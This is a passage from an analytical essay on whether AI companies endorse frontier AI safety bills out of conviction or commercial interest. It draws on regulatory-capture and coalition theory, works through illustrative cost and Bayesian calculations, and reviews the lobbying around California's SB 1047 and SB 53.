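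Peltzman had seen how strong such resistance could be. In 1970 and 1971 he served on a government committee that wanted more competition in rail and road freight. Truck companies and the Teamsters, the truckers' union, lobbied together against the plan because regulated prices kept profits and wages high. The railways and the shippers, who would have gained from competition, hardly lobbied. The Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, told the committee that his members were frightened of the truckers, and the plan failed. But in 1975 Ford, as president, made the same reform a priority, and within five years Congress had enacted all of it. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation and the rising cost of rescuing bankrupt railways, and recalls that the alliance of truck companies and Teamsters essentially disintegrated.

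If Peltzman is right, an AI company that endorses a new frontier AI bill is acting unusually for a regulated firm. Economists have suggested that a company might do so out of self-interest, because the bill may hurt its competitors more than it hurts the company or because it may prevent something worse.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can hardly tell a legislature that it supports a bill because the bill will hurt its competitors, so it helps to have allies with a better argument. Bruce Yandle noticed this after he went to work in 1976 for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations. He had expected to teach regulators some economics, but he found that companies did not always object to costly rules, and that some were afraid he might succeed in abolishing them.

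In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) explained that Baptists support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support the same laws because they can sell more illegal liquor when the legal shops are shut. He thought private interests gained most from politics when there was a serious public concern of this kind, because a legislator could then favour them while appearing to serve everyone.

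Bootleggers and Baptists need not share beliefs or even speak to each other. If they never coordinate, they are not an advocacy coalition in the ACF's sense. They share only their support for one particular law, and many changes to it would divide them. If a state replaced its Sunday closing law with a campaign to arrest bootleggers, for example, the Baptists would probably welcome a change that hurt the bootleggers.

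The arrangement can also break up without any change in the law. Yandle listed several things that could make a rule less valuable to the companies it protects, including new technology, population shifts and changes in the price of labour or materials. AT&T had a protected telephone monopoly, but microwave and satellite technology created businesses that the same rules barred it from entering, and those businesses eventually looked more profitable than the monopoly. Costs and technology change much faster in AI than they did in telephones, so a rule that suits a developer this year may not suit it for long.

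Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. One weakness is that it is too easy to apply, since a company that supports a law out of conviction and happens to profit from it looks the same as a bootlegger. Finding a bootlegger also does not show that the Baptists are wrong. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. Large firms can afford the expensive tests far more easily than small ones, but the rule may still be good for patients.

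### When a costly rule is profitable

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) worked out when a company profits from imposing costs on its competitors. They compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive its rivals out and has to hope it can recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can benefit immediately, even if they all stay in business, because they will produce less and it can then charge more or sell more. It may not need to spend much, either. For example, a compulsory product standard can exclude competitors at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

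A simple example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a bill would cost an AI developer *a* and its main rival *b*, and that a share *s* of the difference would come back to the developer as extra profit, through customers it wins or higher prices. It should support the bill if

*s*(*b* − *a*) > *a*.

If the bill costs the developer 2 and its rival 10, and *s* is 0.3, the developer gains 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4. This exceeds its own cost of 2, so it supports the bill. Now suppose the rival adopts most of the required practices anyway, perhaps because large customers insist on them. The bill would then add only 5 to the rival's costs, and the developer would gain 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 0.9. The developer should now oppose the bill, even though neither the text nor its own cost of complying has changed.

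In this example, the developer supports the bill only if the rival's cost is at least about 8.7, more than four times its own. A bill that hurts competitors only a little more than the developer won't win its support. But a developer that already does most of what the bill requires would support it at a much lower rival cost. If its own cost were 0.5 instead of 2, it would still gain from the bill when the rival's cost was 5, because 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35, which is more than 0.5.

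Salop and Scheffman derived a similar condition for a large firm that faces many small competitors. The large firm profits if

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + *e* / [(1 − *m*) × *f*].

Here ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), ΔAC is the rise in the large firm's average cost, and *m* is the large firm's market share. The terms *e* and *f* measure how strongly customers and the small firms, respectively, respond to a change in price. If *m* is 0.5, *e* is 0.5 and *f* is 2, then the right-hand side is 1.5, so the strategy is profitable as long as the small firms' marginal cost rises by more than 1.5 times as much as the large firm's average cost. If customers are more likely to stop buying when the price rises, and *e* is 2, the small firms' marginal cost has to rise by more than three times as much.

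Whether regulation leads a competitor to raise its prices depends on which costs rise. A safety plan costs the same to write however many customers a developer serves, so it does not directly raise the cost of serving one more, and a competitor that stays in the market has no immediate reason to charge more. If the expense were large enough, the competitor might leave the market or never enter. A duty to monitor every user's requests would affect prices more directly. A frontier AI bill that mainly requires documents would therefore probably do little to hurt a rival that can afford to write them.

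Climate policy offers a closer comparison than Sunday closing laws. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) argued that firms may support climate regulation that costs them money if their competitors would pay more. For example, a power company that burns gas may support a carbon price because it would raise the costs of a company that burns coal by roughly twice as much per unit of electricity.

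A firm's position may also depend on its suppliers and customers. Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021), in *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition*, found that opposition to American climate policy extended beyond heavy polluters to firms that traded with them. Support for a law could presumably spread the same way. A start-up that builds its product on one developer's model has some reason to favour a law that helps that developer, unless it fears the developer will then raise prices.

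### Choosing the lesser evil

Some companies support a bill although they would prefer no law. Such strategic support can be rational even when the bill gives the company no advantage over its competitors.

Suppose a bill would cost a company $5 million. If the bill fails, there is a 40 percent chance that the legislature will pass a harsher law costing the company $20 million. The expected cost of defeating the bill is 0.4 × $20 million = $8 million, so the company does better to support it. If the chance of the harsher law is only 20 percent, the expected cost is $4 million, and the company does better to oppose the bill. The company switches from support to opposition when the chance of the harsher law falls below 25 percent.

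This assumes that passing the mild bill rules out the harsh one. If there were still a 10 percent chance that the legislature would add a law costing a further 20, the expected cost of the mild bill would be 7, only just below 8. A company in this position has a strong reason to ask for guarantees, which could include preemption in a federal bill.

The company's support in this example depends on people outside the alliance. Campaigners who demand a strict law make companies more willing to accept a moderate one, even if they despise the moderate bill. An election that brings in legislators hostile to regulation could have the opposite effect. The company would then abandon the bill even though its costs and beliefs had not changed, and its allies in the safety groups might feel betrayed.

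Political scientists have long disagreed about such support in the history of the American welfare state. Some employers endorsed the Social Security Act of 1935, but Hacker and Pierson (2002) warned in *Business Power and Social Policy* that this did not mean they wanted it. The Depression had weakened business politically, and Hacker and Pierson argued that employers were making the best of a bad situation. Peter Swenson thought some employers had better reasons to support the Act. Firms that already paid for benefits, for instance, could gain if the law imposed similar costs on competitors that did not. Broockman (2012) took up the dispute in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, arguing that business support for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, was not merely strategic.

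In this dispute, a sincere supporter is one who prefers the law to no law, even if its reasons are entirely self-interested. An employer that wanted Medicare so that the government would take over its retired workers' medical bills would be sincere in this sense. Showing that an AI company sincerely supports a bill would therefore establish only that its support should survive if the threat of a harsher law went away, not that the company shares a safety group's beliefs.

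Hacker and Pierson's warning seems right, because an endorsement shows what a company chose from the options it thought it had. But it would be a mistake to assume that all corporate support is strategic. A company that benefits from a law has reason to support it without any threat, and Salop and Scheffman's condition shows that even an expensive rule can benefit a company.

### The capture charge reaches AI

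People who accuse a company of seeking rules for its own benefit usually speak of regulatory capture. People now associate the phrase with George Stigler, although he never used it in his famous article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His theory originally concerned a whole industry that acquires regulation. The narrower accusation in AI is that some companies want regulation to hold back others.

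The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, popularized Yandle's story in this debate. In "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI", a section of *AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he described the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and the bootleggers as those who would make money from regulation. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," he wrote (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). He predicted that the bootleggers would get a cartel and protection from competition, and he called the Baptists naive.

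Fortune (2023) reported in July that Andreessen had set Yandle's bootlegger story in the Prohibition era, when criminals got rich because alcohol was illegal everywhere. In Yandle's version, the bootleggers only wanted bars shut on Sundays. That version fits frontier AI bills better, since the bills do not ban the product and the companies that support them would have to comply.

Andreessen had some evidence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had recommended that the government license AI systems above a certain level of capability, although he said that he too opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023). A licence is a classic barrier to entry, and Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter it. But by Andreessen's own logic, his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has as clear a commercial interest as the companies he criticised,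 because it invests in young AI companies.

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering and blamed it for the rush of state AI laws. A draft executive order dated 19 November named no company but, according to Hashim, whose publication Transformer printed the full draft, blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as those in California and Colorado. The order would have set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they interfered with commerce between states. Hashim observed that this closely resembled an idea Andreessen Horowitz had published in September.

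*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. The draft's resemblance to what investors wanted therefore does not prove the reverse accusation, that investors had captured the White House. The officials who wrote it may already have held the same view of state laws. Likewise, a state could pass a law that Anthropic likes for reasons that have nothing to do with Anthropic.

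Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks in October 2025 that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard. His argument about customers appeals to Anthropic's commercial interest, and it is a fairly good one. It is weaker for start-ups that train their own models, since a company can be glad to have thousands of small customers and still prefer not to have another competitor.

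### Capture by preventing rules

Andreessen and Sacks were worried about companies that seek regulation, but specialists seem more worried about companies that avoid it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture might happen in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that the industry would cause regulation to be absent, weak, or too focused on some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way for the industry to exert influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research.

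Seventeen interviews cannot establish how often any of this happens, and experts who agree to talk about capture may be unusually concerned about it. But the finding agrees with Peltzman's history, in which industries mostly resisted new rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) similarly argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in calling for more evidence first, because the call sounds reasonable and delays the rules. It also reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. Readers therefore could not take those affiliations into account, although the affiliations don't make the article wrong.

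Companies might also capture regulators by flooding them with technical information. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments that companies, campaign groups, universities and others sent to American federal agencies about AI. They found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. After adjusting for the length of comments, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while governments, universities and campaign groups cited more research and legal sources.

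This is evidence against one method of capture, but much weaker evidence against capture in general, because a company with good access to officials may not need to put its best arguments in a public comment. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Federal comments are also separate from the state laws that Sacks complained about, which legislators write.

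### Who benefits from an exemption

The capture charge against supporters of frontier AI bills is strongest if the bills would crush small companies. An exemption for small developers considerably weakens that part of the charge. In the example above, an exempt rival has no compliance costs. A developer that spends 2 on compliance loses another 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 because its rival is now relatively cheaper, leaving it 2.6 worse off. Such a bill would therefore be a poor way for a developer to get rid of start-ups.

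The bill's exemption for small AI developers does not settle what its supporters intended. Stigler noticed that politics tends to favour small firms because they have more influence over legislators than their market share would suggest. When the American government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 percent. That difference does not show that the quotas weren't meant to enrich the oil industry. Legislators may similarly exempt small developers because there are many of them, whatever the bill's corporate supporters would have preferred.

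The protection may also not last. Ball argues that thresholds based on a model's characteristics will gradually cover more companies, because today's frontier model will soon be ordinary. They could eventually cover smaller firms that might lack the means to comply. A bill could then raise costs for a large developer's small competitors years after it passed, even if nobody planned it. A revenue threshold is less prone to this problem, since a start-up does not cross it merely because training has become cheaper. But a successful start-up will eventually cross it, so its investors may still object.

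Exemptions do not affect rivalry among the large developers, which all have to comply. A careful developer could gain from a bill at the expense of a careless one of the same size. The gain is probably small if the bill mainly asks for documents, because writing them costs very little for a company with billions in revenue. It could be much larger if the bill required developers to delay a release until its safeguards were adequate, because a developer that was already prepared would then have the market to itself for a while.

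A safety group might not mind that a careful developer profits from a law they both support. If the law punishes carelessness, careful companies ought to do better under it, and their profit is part of what makes the law work. But the developer benefits only while its rivals are less careful. Once they catch up, the safety group has what it wanted, but the developer no longer has a commercial reason to defend the law.

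## Telling belief from interest in a company's position

If a developer kept defending a safety law after its competitors had caught up, that would be a good sign that it believed in the law. But one can object that belief and interest are not really distinct, because a company acts on what its managers think its interests are, and what they think is a belief. On this view, the interest account is just the part of the belief account that deals with money.

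The objection is right about how companies decide. Two developers with the same products and customers could reach opposite conclusions about an audit requirement if only one of them expected a disaster that would ruin the whole industry. Elinor Ostrom was willing to assume people's interests, as Schlager points out, whereas researchers using the ACF must find out what each actor believes. A researcher who assumed that every developer wants lax rules would misread the one that expects a disaster.

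But the accounts still differ about which belief keeps a company in a coalition. Suppose a company supports an audit requirement because it expects to win customers from less careful competitors and because it thinks advanced AI is dangerous. If its managers would drop the bill on learning that no customers would switch, they are in the coalition out of commercial interest. If they would still support it then, but would stop on learning that the dangers were exaggerated, they are there because of their belief about the dangers, which is the kind of belief central to the ACF. Nobody can run this experiment on a real company, though events sometimes come close.

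One could also try to merge the accounts from the other direction, by counting a campaigner's satisfaction at doing good as a kind of self-interest. Schlager cites the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who complained that this treats a taste for self-sacrifice like a taste for Pepsi. Once everything counts as satisfaction, the concept no longer explains anything, which is why Olson had declined to stretch his own theory that far. Narrow self-interest at least makes predictions, and some of them are wrong. In experiments that Schlager reviews, people consistently gave more to a common fund than was profitable for them, and they gave more again if they could talk first. In one such experiment, groups in which everybody had promised to cooperate contributed much more than other groups, although each person would have earned more by breaking the promise. (These were individuals, of course, and a company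 with shareholders may behave differently.)

### Self-interest in the ACF

Paul Sabatier accepted that coalitions of convenience existed but rejected the idea that short-term self-interest would make them the usual form of alliance. Some researchers had found lasting coalitions and others only brief ones. Zafonte and Sabatier (2004), in *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, attributed this to a lack of systematic long-term studies and a failure to separate disputes over fundamental matters from disputes over secondary ones. So they analysed organisations' testimony about car pollution from 1963 to 1989. The coalitions were fairly stable, even through the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the elections of 1980. But Zafonte and Sabatier found little support for the ACF's prediction that broad beliefs would be more stable than narrow ones.

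This stability is only weak evidence against the interest account, because stakes can be stable too. A carmaker had much the same commercial reason to resist pollution controls in 1989 as in 1963. Zafonte and Sabatier wrote of fundamental and secondary "beliefs/interests", and their result could reflect either beliefs or interests.

The offshore oil study has the same limitation. Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair sorted actors by the views they expressed on leasing, environmental regulation and the proper role of coastal states. Oil companies wanted to drill throughout the study period, so the interest account also predicts that they would stay in one camp. It explains the environmental groups less well, because they were just as steady and had no oil revenue at stake.

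One ACF hypothesis is that purposive leaders are more constrained than material ones in what they can say. People join a campaign group largely because of what it stands for, so a leader who changes the message may lose members. An oil company's shareholders probably do not mind whether it argues for a lease on grounds of energy security or jobs, as long as it gets the lease. Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed results for the set of hypotheses that includes this one, because studies have found members both staying in coalitions and defecting from them.

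If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to be careful when they infer beliefs from statements. A campaign group could repeat the same position for ten years because its donors insist on it, even after its leaders have begun to doubt it, and a company could change its argument every year while pursuing the same aim.

In *Bringing interests back in*, Szarka (2010) applied coalition theories to European wind power policies and linked coalitions' preferences to the policy instruments that governments chose. He found support for the ACF, but argued that it would explain more if it took account of both self-interest and the public interest. He also thought that coalition theories only partly explained policy change, especially in new subsystems. This is a reason for caution in applying them to AI policy, which is newer than wind power policy was in 2010.

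### Material beliefs and sunken munitions

Szarka wanted to add interests to the ACF's account. Pechmann and Hinkel did so in the framework's own vocabulary, by placing material beliefs in the same hierarchy as purposive ones. A researcher can then use the same terms to describe a firm that wants contracts and a group that wants clean seas, and ask how they came to work together.

The German munitions subsystem changed over about twenty years. At first, a single coalition dominated it and preserved the status quo. Competing coalitions then formed, and the subsystem eventually became collaborative, which made policy change possible. ACF researchers usually expect such collaboration to come from negotiation between opponents. Pechmann and Hinkel found that it could also arise when coalitions dissolved, new actors arrived, and beliefs aligned across groups.

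It is hard to tell whether this alignment meant that the material actors had come to care about the sea or had noticed that cleaning it could be profitable. The public debate was changing as well. In a related project, Pechmann (2024), in *Discursive Use of Scientific Information*, examined about 250 newspaper articles and a number of interviews. He set out to confirm that the dominant story had changed from describing the risk as too uncertain to address and clearance as too expensive, to describing an unpredictable threat to consumers and the environment. He dates wide acceptance of the need for systematic clearance to 2021.

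The federal budget then provided 100 million euros for an immediate action programme, and full clearance will take a generation, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Unexploded munitions in the sea*. By the end of the period, a firm able to clear munitions would therefore have had two reasons to join the campaign, protecting the sea and winning future contracts. Campaigning in 2005, when no contracts were expected, would be better evidence of conviction, although the firm could also have been trying to create a market.

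Pechmann and Hinkel found that each type of actor was more flexible in voicing the other type's beliefs, which challenged the hypothesis about purposive leaders. This finding may matter more for AI than the case itself. The pattern might arise because a company sounds greedy if it asks for a law to raise its profits, but can talk about public safety as much as it likes. Similarly, a safety group would upset its members by compromising on safety, but few of them would object if it added that the law would create jobs.

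If this holds beyond Germany, a company's statements about the good of society are weak evidence of its beliefs, because it can make them more freely than any others. But this is only one case, and it involved old bombs in a country whose politics reward compromise.

### Does the concept make the ACF unfalsifiable?

If self-interest counts as a belief, the ACF is right whether conviction or money holds an alliance together, because allies with a shared financial interest also share "material beliefs." Etzioni objected that a theory explains little if it treats every motive as satisfaction, and the same objection applies to a theory that treats every motive as a belief.

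Schlager had faced a similar problem when she added collective action to the ACF in 1995. She wanted to know whether her addition was a positive or a "degenerative" expansion, and proposed to settle this by deriving new hypotheses that could turn out to be false. (The terms come from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who criticised researchers for protecting a theory with additions that predict nothing new.)

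The concept of material beliefs can meet this standard if researchers first classify the actors from their accounts, funding and membership, and then predict what they will do. For example, they could predict that the material actors will leave when a subsidy ends and the purposive ones will stay. If they instead waited to see who left and then attributed material beliefs to those actors, no result could count against the concept. Pechmann and Hinkel's finding about what actors can say counts in the concept's favour because a study of another field could refute the finding.

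Gerstenberg and Schnapp, in *Instruments as Belief-Driven Entities*, propose a different addition, a separate category for strategic considerations within the belief system. This seems a better description of strategic support, which does not require a company to change its view of the bill. But they think the levels of belief form a web rather than a strict hierarchy, so a change in secondary beliefs could change core beliefs. Without the hierarchy, the ACF would lose one of its more easily tested predictions, that people give up secondary beliefs first.

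The concept of material beliefs is probably more useful for organising the evidence than for explaining it. It leaves the ACF's central claim, that shared policy core beliefs hold allies together, testable as long as researchers don't count material beliefs as part of the policy core. The claim would then be false of any coalition whose members shared only an expected profit.

### Four tests

The most direct evidence of belief is a company's support for a measure that costs it more than it costs its competitors, because the company can't profit from such a measure by raising rivals' costs. For example, a developer with unusually large models might ask for audits priced by model size.

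Outsiders rarely know what a rule will cost a company. The company knows best, but it has a reason to exaggerate the cost. A rule that is expensive now can also pay off later if it discourages a competitor that would have entered the market in two years. And a company may accept a measure that hurts it more than anyone else because it fears a harsher law.

Another test is whether a company's position changes when its stakes change but the evidence about the problem does not. American electric utilities came close to providing such a case when the federal government proposed the Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut carbon emissions from power stations. Some states already made their utilities pay for cleaner power, so the federal rule would add less to those companies' costs. Utilities also had a reason to agree with their state governments, which could impose further costs on them. The study that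 described this *home state effect* compared the utilities' positions, and the lobbying coalitions they joined, with the strictness of state policy and the views of state governments. The results were consistent with both explanations. Since the science of climate change was the same in every state, this is good evidence that interests influenced the companies' positions, but it is not conclusive, because utilities in states with strict climate rules may also have managers who worry more about the climate.

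The same reasoning applies to AI. A federal law similar to a state's frontier AI law should add less cost for a developer that already has to comply with the state law than for one that does not. If a developer began to support the federal law once the state law applied to it, without new evidence of danger, the change in position would look like commercial interest.

The reverse case, in which people change their minds while their stakes stay the same, is harder to find among companies. Schlager describes one among officials. According to the political scientist Paul Quirk, no major economic group was actively asking for deregulation when the United States deregulated its airlines and trucking. In telecommunications, officials went ahead despite organised opposition from the telephone companies. Quirk argued that policy experts had, over more than a decade, become convinced of the benefits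 of competition, and that some of them had then reached important posts. Peltzman instead attributed the deregulation of trucking to inflation and failing railways. Even if Quirk is right, the officials did not have to make a living under the new rules, so we can learn little from them about what a company would do.

Stakes and evidence often change together, and when they do, neither version of the test works. If an AI model helped someone carry out a serious attack, developers would learn something about the danger and would also face lawsuits and angry customers. A developer that then began to support regulation could be responding to either. People may not be able to separate the two even in their own minds. Moyson (2016), who studied the liberalisation of European network industries, found signs of an "interest shift" when policy actors assessed their preferences over time. The shift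 did not depend on how important their interests were to them in everyday life, and it had only a limited influence on what they learned about policy.

Researchers can also check whether a company is consistent across issues. If its managers believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, this should affect their position on audits, liability and chip exports, not only on a bill that suits them. But a steady commercial interest can also make a company consistent, as demand for chips may have done for Amazon and Microsoft. A sincere believer can also look inconsistent by supporting one safety bill and opposing the next because it is badly written. This is compatible with the ACF, in which allies may disagree about secondary matters. The test is useful only if researchers write down beforehand how they expect a company with each motive to respond to each bill.

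Finally, one can compare what a company tells legislators in private with what it tells the public. A company that praises a bill in a press release but privately asks senators to gut it does not want the bill as it stands. If the two positions match, that is evidence that the company means what it says, though it doesn't show the company's reasons. Amazon's cloud unit supported the GAIN AI Act in private, where it could win no public credit, so it presumably did want the bill. But a buyer of scarce chips would want it whatever it believed about China.

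A mismatch can also mislead. A company that wants a strict law may ask for a weaker one in private because it expects the strict one to fail. It may also belong to a trade association that lobbies against the law on behalf of other members. Journalists are more likely to report that a company contradicted itself than that it told everyone the same thing, so the known cases will make companies look less sincere than they are.

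### How much an endorsement should count

None of these tests is decisive, but some results should change an observer's mind more than others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out by how much. Let the belief hypothesis be that a company would support strict AI rules even at some cost to its profits, and the interest hypothesis that it supports them only when it expects to gain. Then

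P(belief | endorsement) = P(belief) × *L*_B / [P(belief) × *L*_B + P(interest) × *L*_I],

where *L*_B is the chance that a company moved by belief would endorse the bill, and *L*_I the chance that a company moved by interest would. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, as nobody has measured these chances.

Suppose the observer thinks the company is equally likely to be moved by belief or by interest, and the company endorses a bill that only writes its current practice into law. A company moved by belief might endorse such a bill with a probability of 0.9, and one moved by interest with a probability of 0.7, because endorsing it costs almost nothing and looks good. The endorsement then raises the probability of belief only from 50 percent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56 percent.

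Now suppose the company endorses a bill that would cost it relatively more than its competitors. Even a believer might hesitate, so its chance of endorsing the bill is 0.7, while a self-interested company's is only 0.2. The probability of belief rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10), or 78 percent. Endorsing the costly bill is much better evidence of belief, even though a believer is less likely to do it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances. That ratio is 3.5 for the costly bill and about 1.3 for the cheap one.

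If a company refused to endorse even the bill that codifies current practice, the probability of belief would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25 percent. For such a bill, a refusal should therefore change an observer's mind far more than an endorsement.

The conclusion depends as much on the starting probability as on the evidence. A sceptic who began with a 20 percent chance that the company believed in its position would reach only 47 percent after the costly endorsement, while someone who began with 80 percent would reach 93 percent. Both would have reasoned correctly and they would still disagree, which may be one reason arguments about companies' motives last so long.

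Multiplying the ratios from several tests is valid only if, once the motive is known, one endorsement does not make the other more likely. On that assumption, the two endorsements together give a ratio of 4.5 and an 82 percent probability of belief. But a single commercial motive could easily explain both, in which case the second endorsement adds little evidence.

### When a belief is good for business

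The most likely such motive is reputation. A developer known for safety may find it easier to sell to banks and hospitals, hire researchers who worry about AI, and get a hearing from officials, so it can profit from publicly supporting an expensive bill. If this raises the chance that a company acting from commercial interest would endorse the bill from 0.2 to 0.5, the endorsement raises the probability of belief from 50 percent to only 58 percent, instead of 78. If the chance rose to 0.7, the endorsement would not be evidence of belief.

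Even private lobbying, where there is no audience to impress, can fail to reveal a company's motives, because it may leak. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $20 million, and secret lobbying would have a 10 percent chance of defeating it. The lobbying is then worth $2 million to the company, before subtracting what it costs. If exposure would do $30 million of damage to the developer's reputation, a chance of exposure above about 7 percent is enough to deter it from lobbying secretly. A purely selfish developer could therefore behave well in private for as long as its reputation was valuable and journalists were paying attention.

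Belief and interest are even harder to separate when the founders' beliefs shape what the company sells. People who are convinced that AI is dangerous might found a company to build it carefully, hire others who agree, spend heavily on safeguards and attract customers who want a cautious supplier. A law requiring safeguards would later suit the company well. An outsider would be right to see a commercial interest in the law, but that interest would exist only because of the founders' belief.

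Something like this happened on a larger scale in German energy policy. Strunz et al. (2015) asked how supporters of renewable energy passed effective policies against the opposition of fossil-fuel interests. They found that ideological and financial support had come to reinforce each other. People's convictions can help pass a law, the law can create companies that depend on it, and those companies can then help defend it. Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt (2019), in *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback*, added this kind of feedback to the ACF, so that a policy's outcomes affect later politics. They applied it to German energy policy between 1983 and 2013, when actors moved from one coalition to another.

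If a company held a belief before it had a commercial interest in it, that order can explain where its position came from. But the position may now depend on the revenue, so the order doesn't show that belief is what ties the company to a coalition. A company can also sincerely hold principles that it profits from.

Separating belief from interest would require a policy that reduces danger but damages the company's reputation for safety. A duty to publish every serious incident might do both if the developer had more incidents to report than its competitors, or was better at detecting them. A company would then have good reason to support the duty if it cared about the danger, but to oppose it if it cared about its image. Even then, some customers might admire the candour, which would improve the company's image. Interviews with the managers, of the kind that Pechmann and Hinkel used, might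 not help, because people who have never had to choose between their beliefs and their revenue may not know which they would give up.

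## AI companies and the state frontier bills

Managers may not know what they would give up for their beliefs, but since 2024 their companies have had to either take positions on a series of state frontier AI bills or visibly avoid doing so. The bills' requirements were heavy at first, then much lighter, then heavier again, so an observer can see which companies changed their positions as the requirements changed.

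### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took about 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill in an analysis of its successor. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down, and would have had to hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death, injury or damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

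OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it wasn't certain. The most surprising supporter was Elon Musk, who said that California should probably pass the bill although his own company, xAI, was building frontier models. (He was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, which the bill would have burdened.)

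Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, which largely replaced SB 1047's controls with disclosure requirements.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But the law does not specify how safe a model has to be. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it codifies voluntary commitments that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, and it creates no new liability for harm caused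 by AI.

The bill's requirements became lighter still as it moved through the legislature. By September 2025 Wiener had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protections, though employees kept theirs, and developers no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they used only internally. The committee said the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry.

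### Who supported SB 53

More than 50 organisations had registered support by the committee's hearing on 11 September. They included AI safety groups, parents' groups, privacy campaigners, a few start-ups, the state's labour federation and a council of iron workers. Anthropic was the only large frontier developer among them. The iron workers and the AI safety groups are unlikely to have shared policy core beliefs about AI, so this looks like a coalition of convenience, at least among its peripheral members.

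The trade associations still opposed the bill after the amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet thanked Wiener for improving it but opposed it unless he amended it further. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. However, the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, since the latest changes had appeared only the week before.

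One of the associations' objections was that SB 53 should apply to risky models whatever the size of the developer, because a small company can build a dangerous model too. Anthropic's letter, by contrast, praised the bill for exempting smaller companies. One would expect the opposite positions if Anthropic wanted the law in order to hurt start-ups and the associations wanted to protect them. The associations may have been sincere, and the expert group had also warned against thresholds based on developer size. They may also have realised that a bill covering start-ups would face more opposition.

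OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear in the committee's register on either side. They may still have taken a side, because a company can leave unpopular work to its trade association, and CCIA's members include Google and Meta. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once opposed. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI could have made that request while opposing the bill or while accepting it on better terms. Meta praised the law after Newsom signed it, but the praise committed Meta to nothing new because it already had to comply.

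Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, when its support could still affect the result, but the endorsement is weak evidence that it acted from belief rather than commercial interest. The company wrote in its letter that the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. It also wrote that without the law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete, which is both a commercial reason and a safety reason. A company could write this because it sincerely worried about a race to cut corners, or because it wanted its competitors to bear costs that it already bore.

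### New York and Illinois

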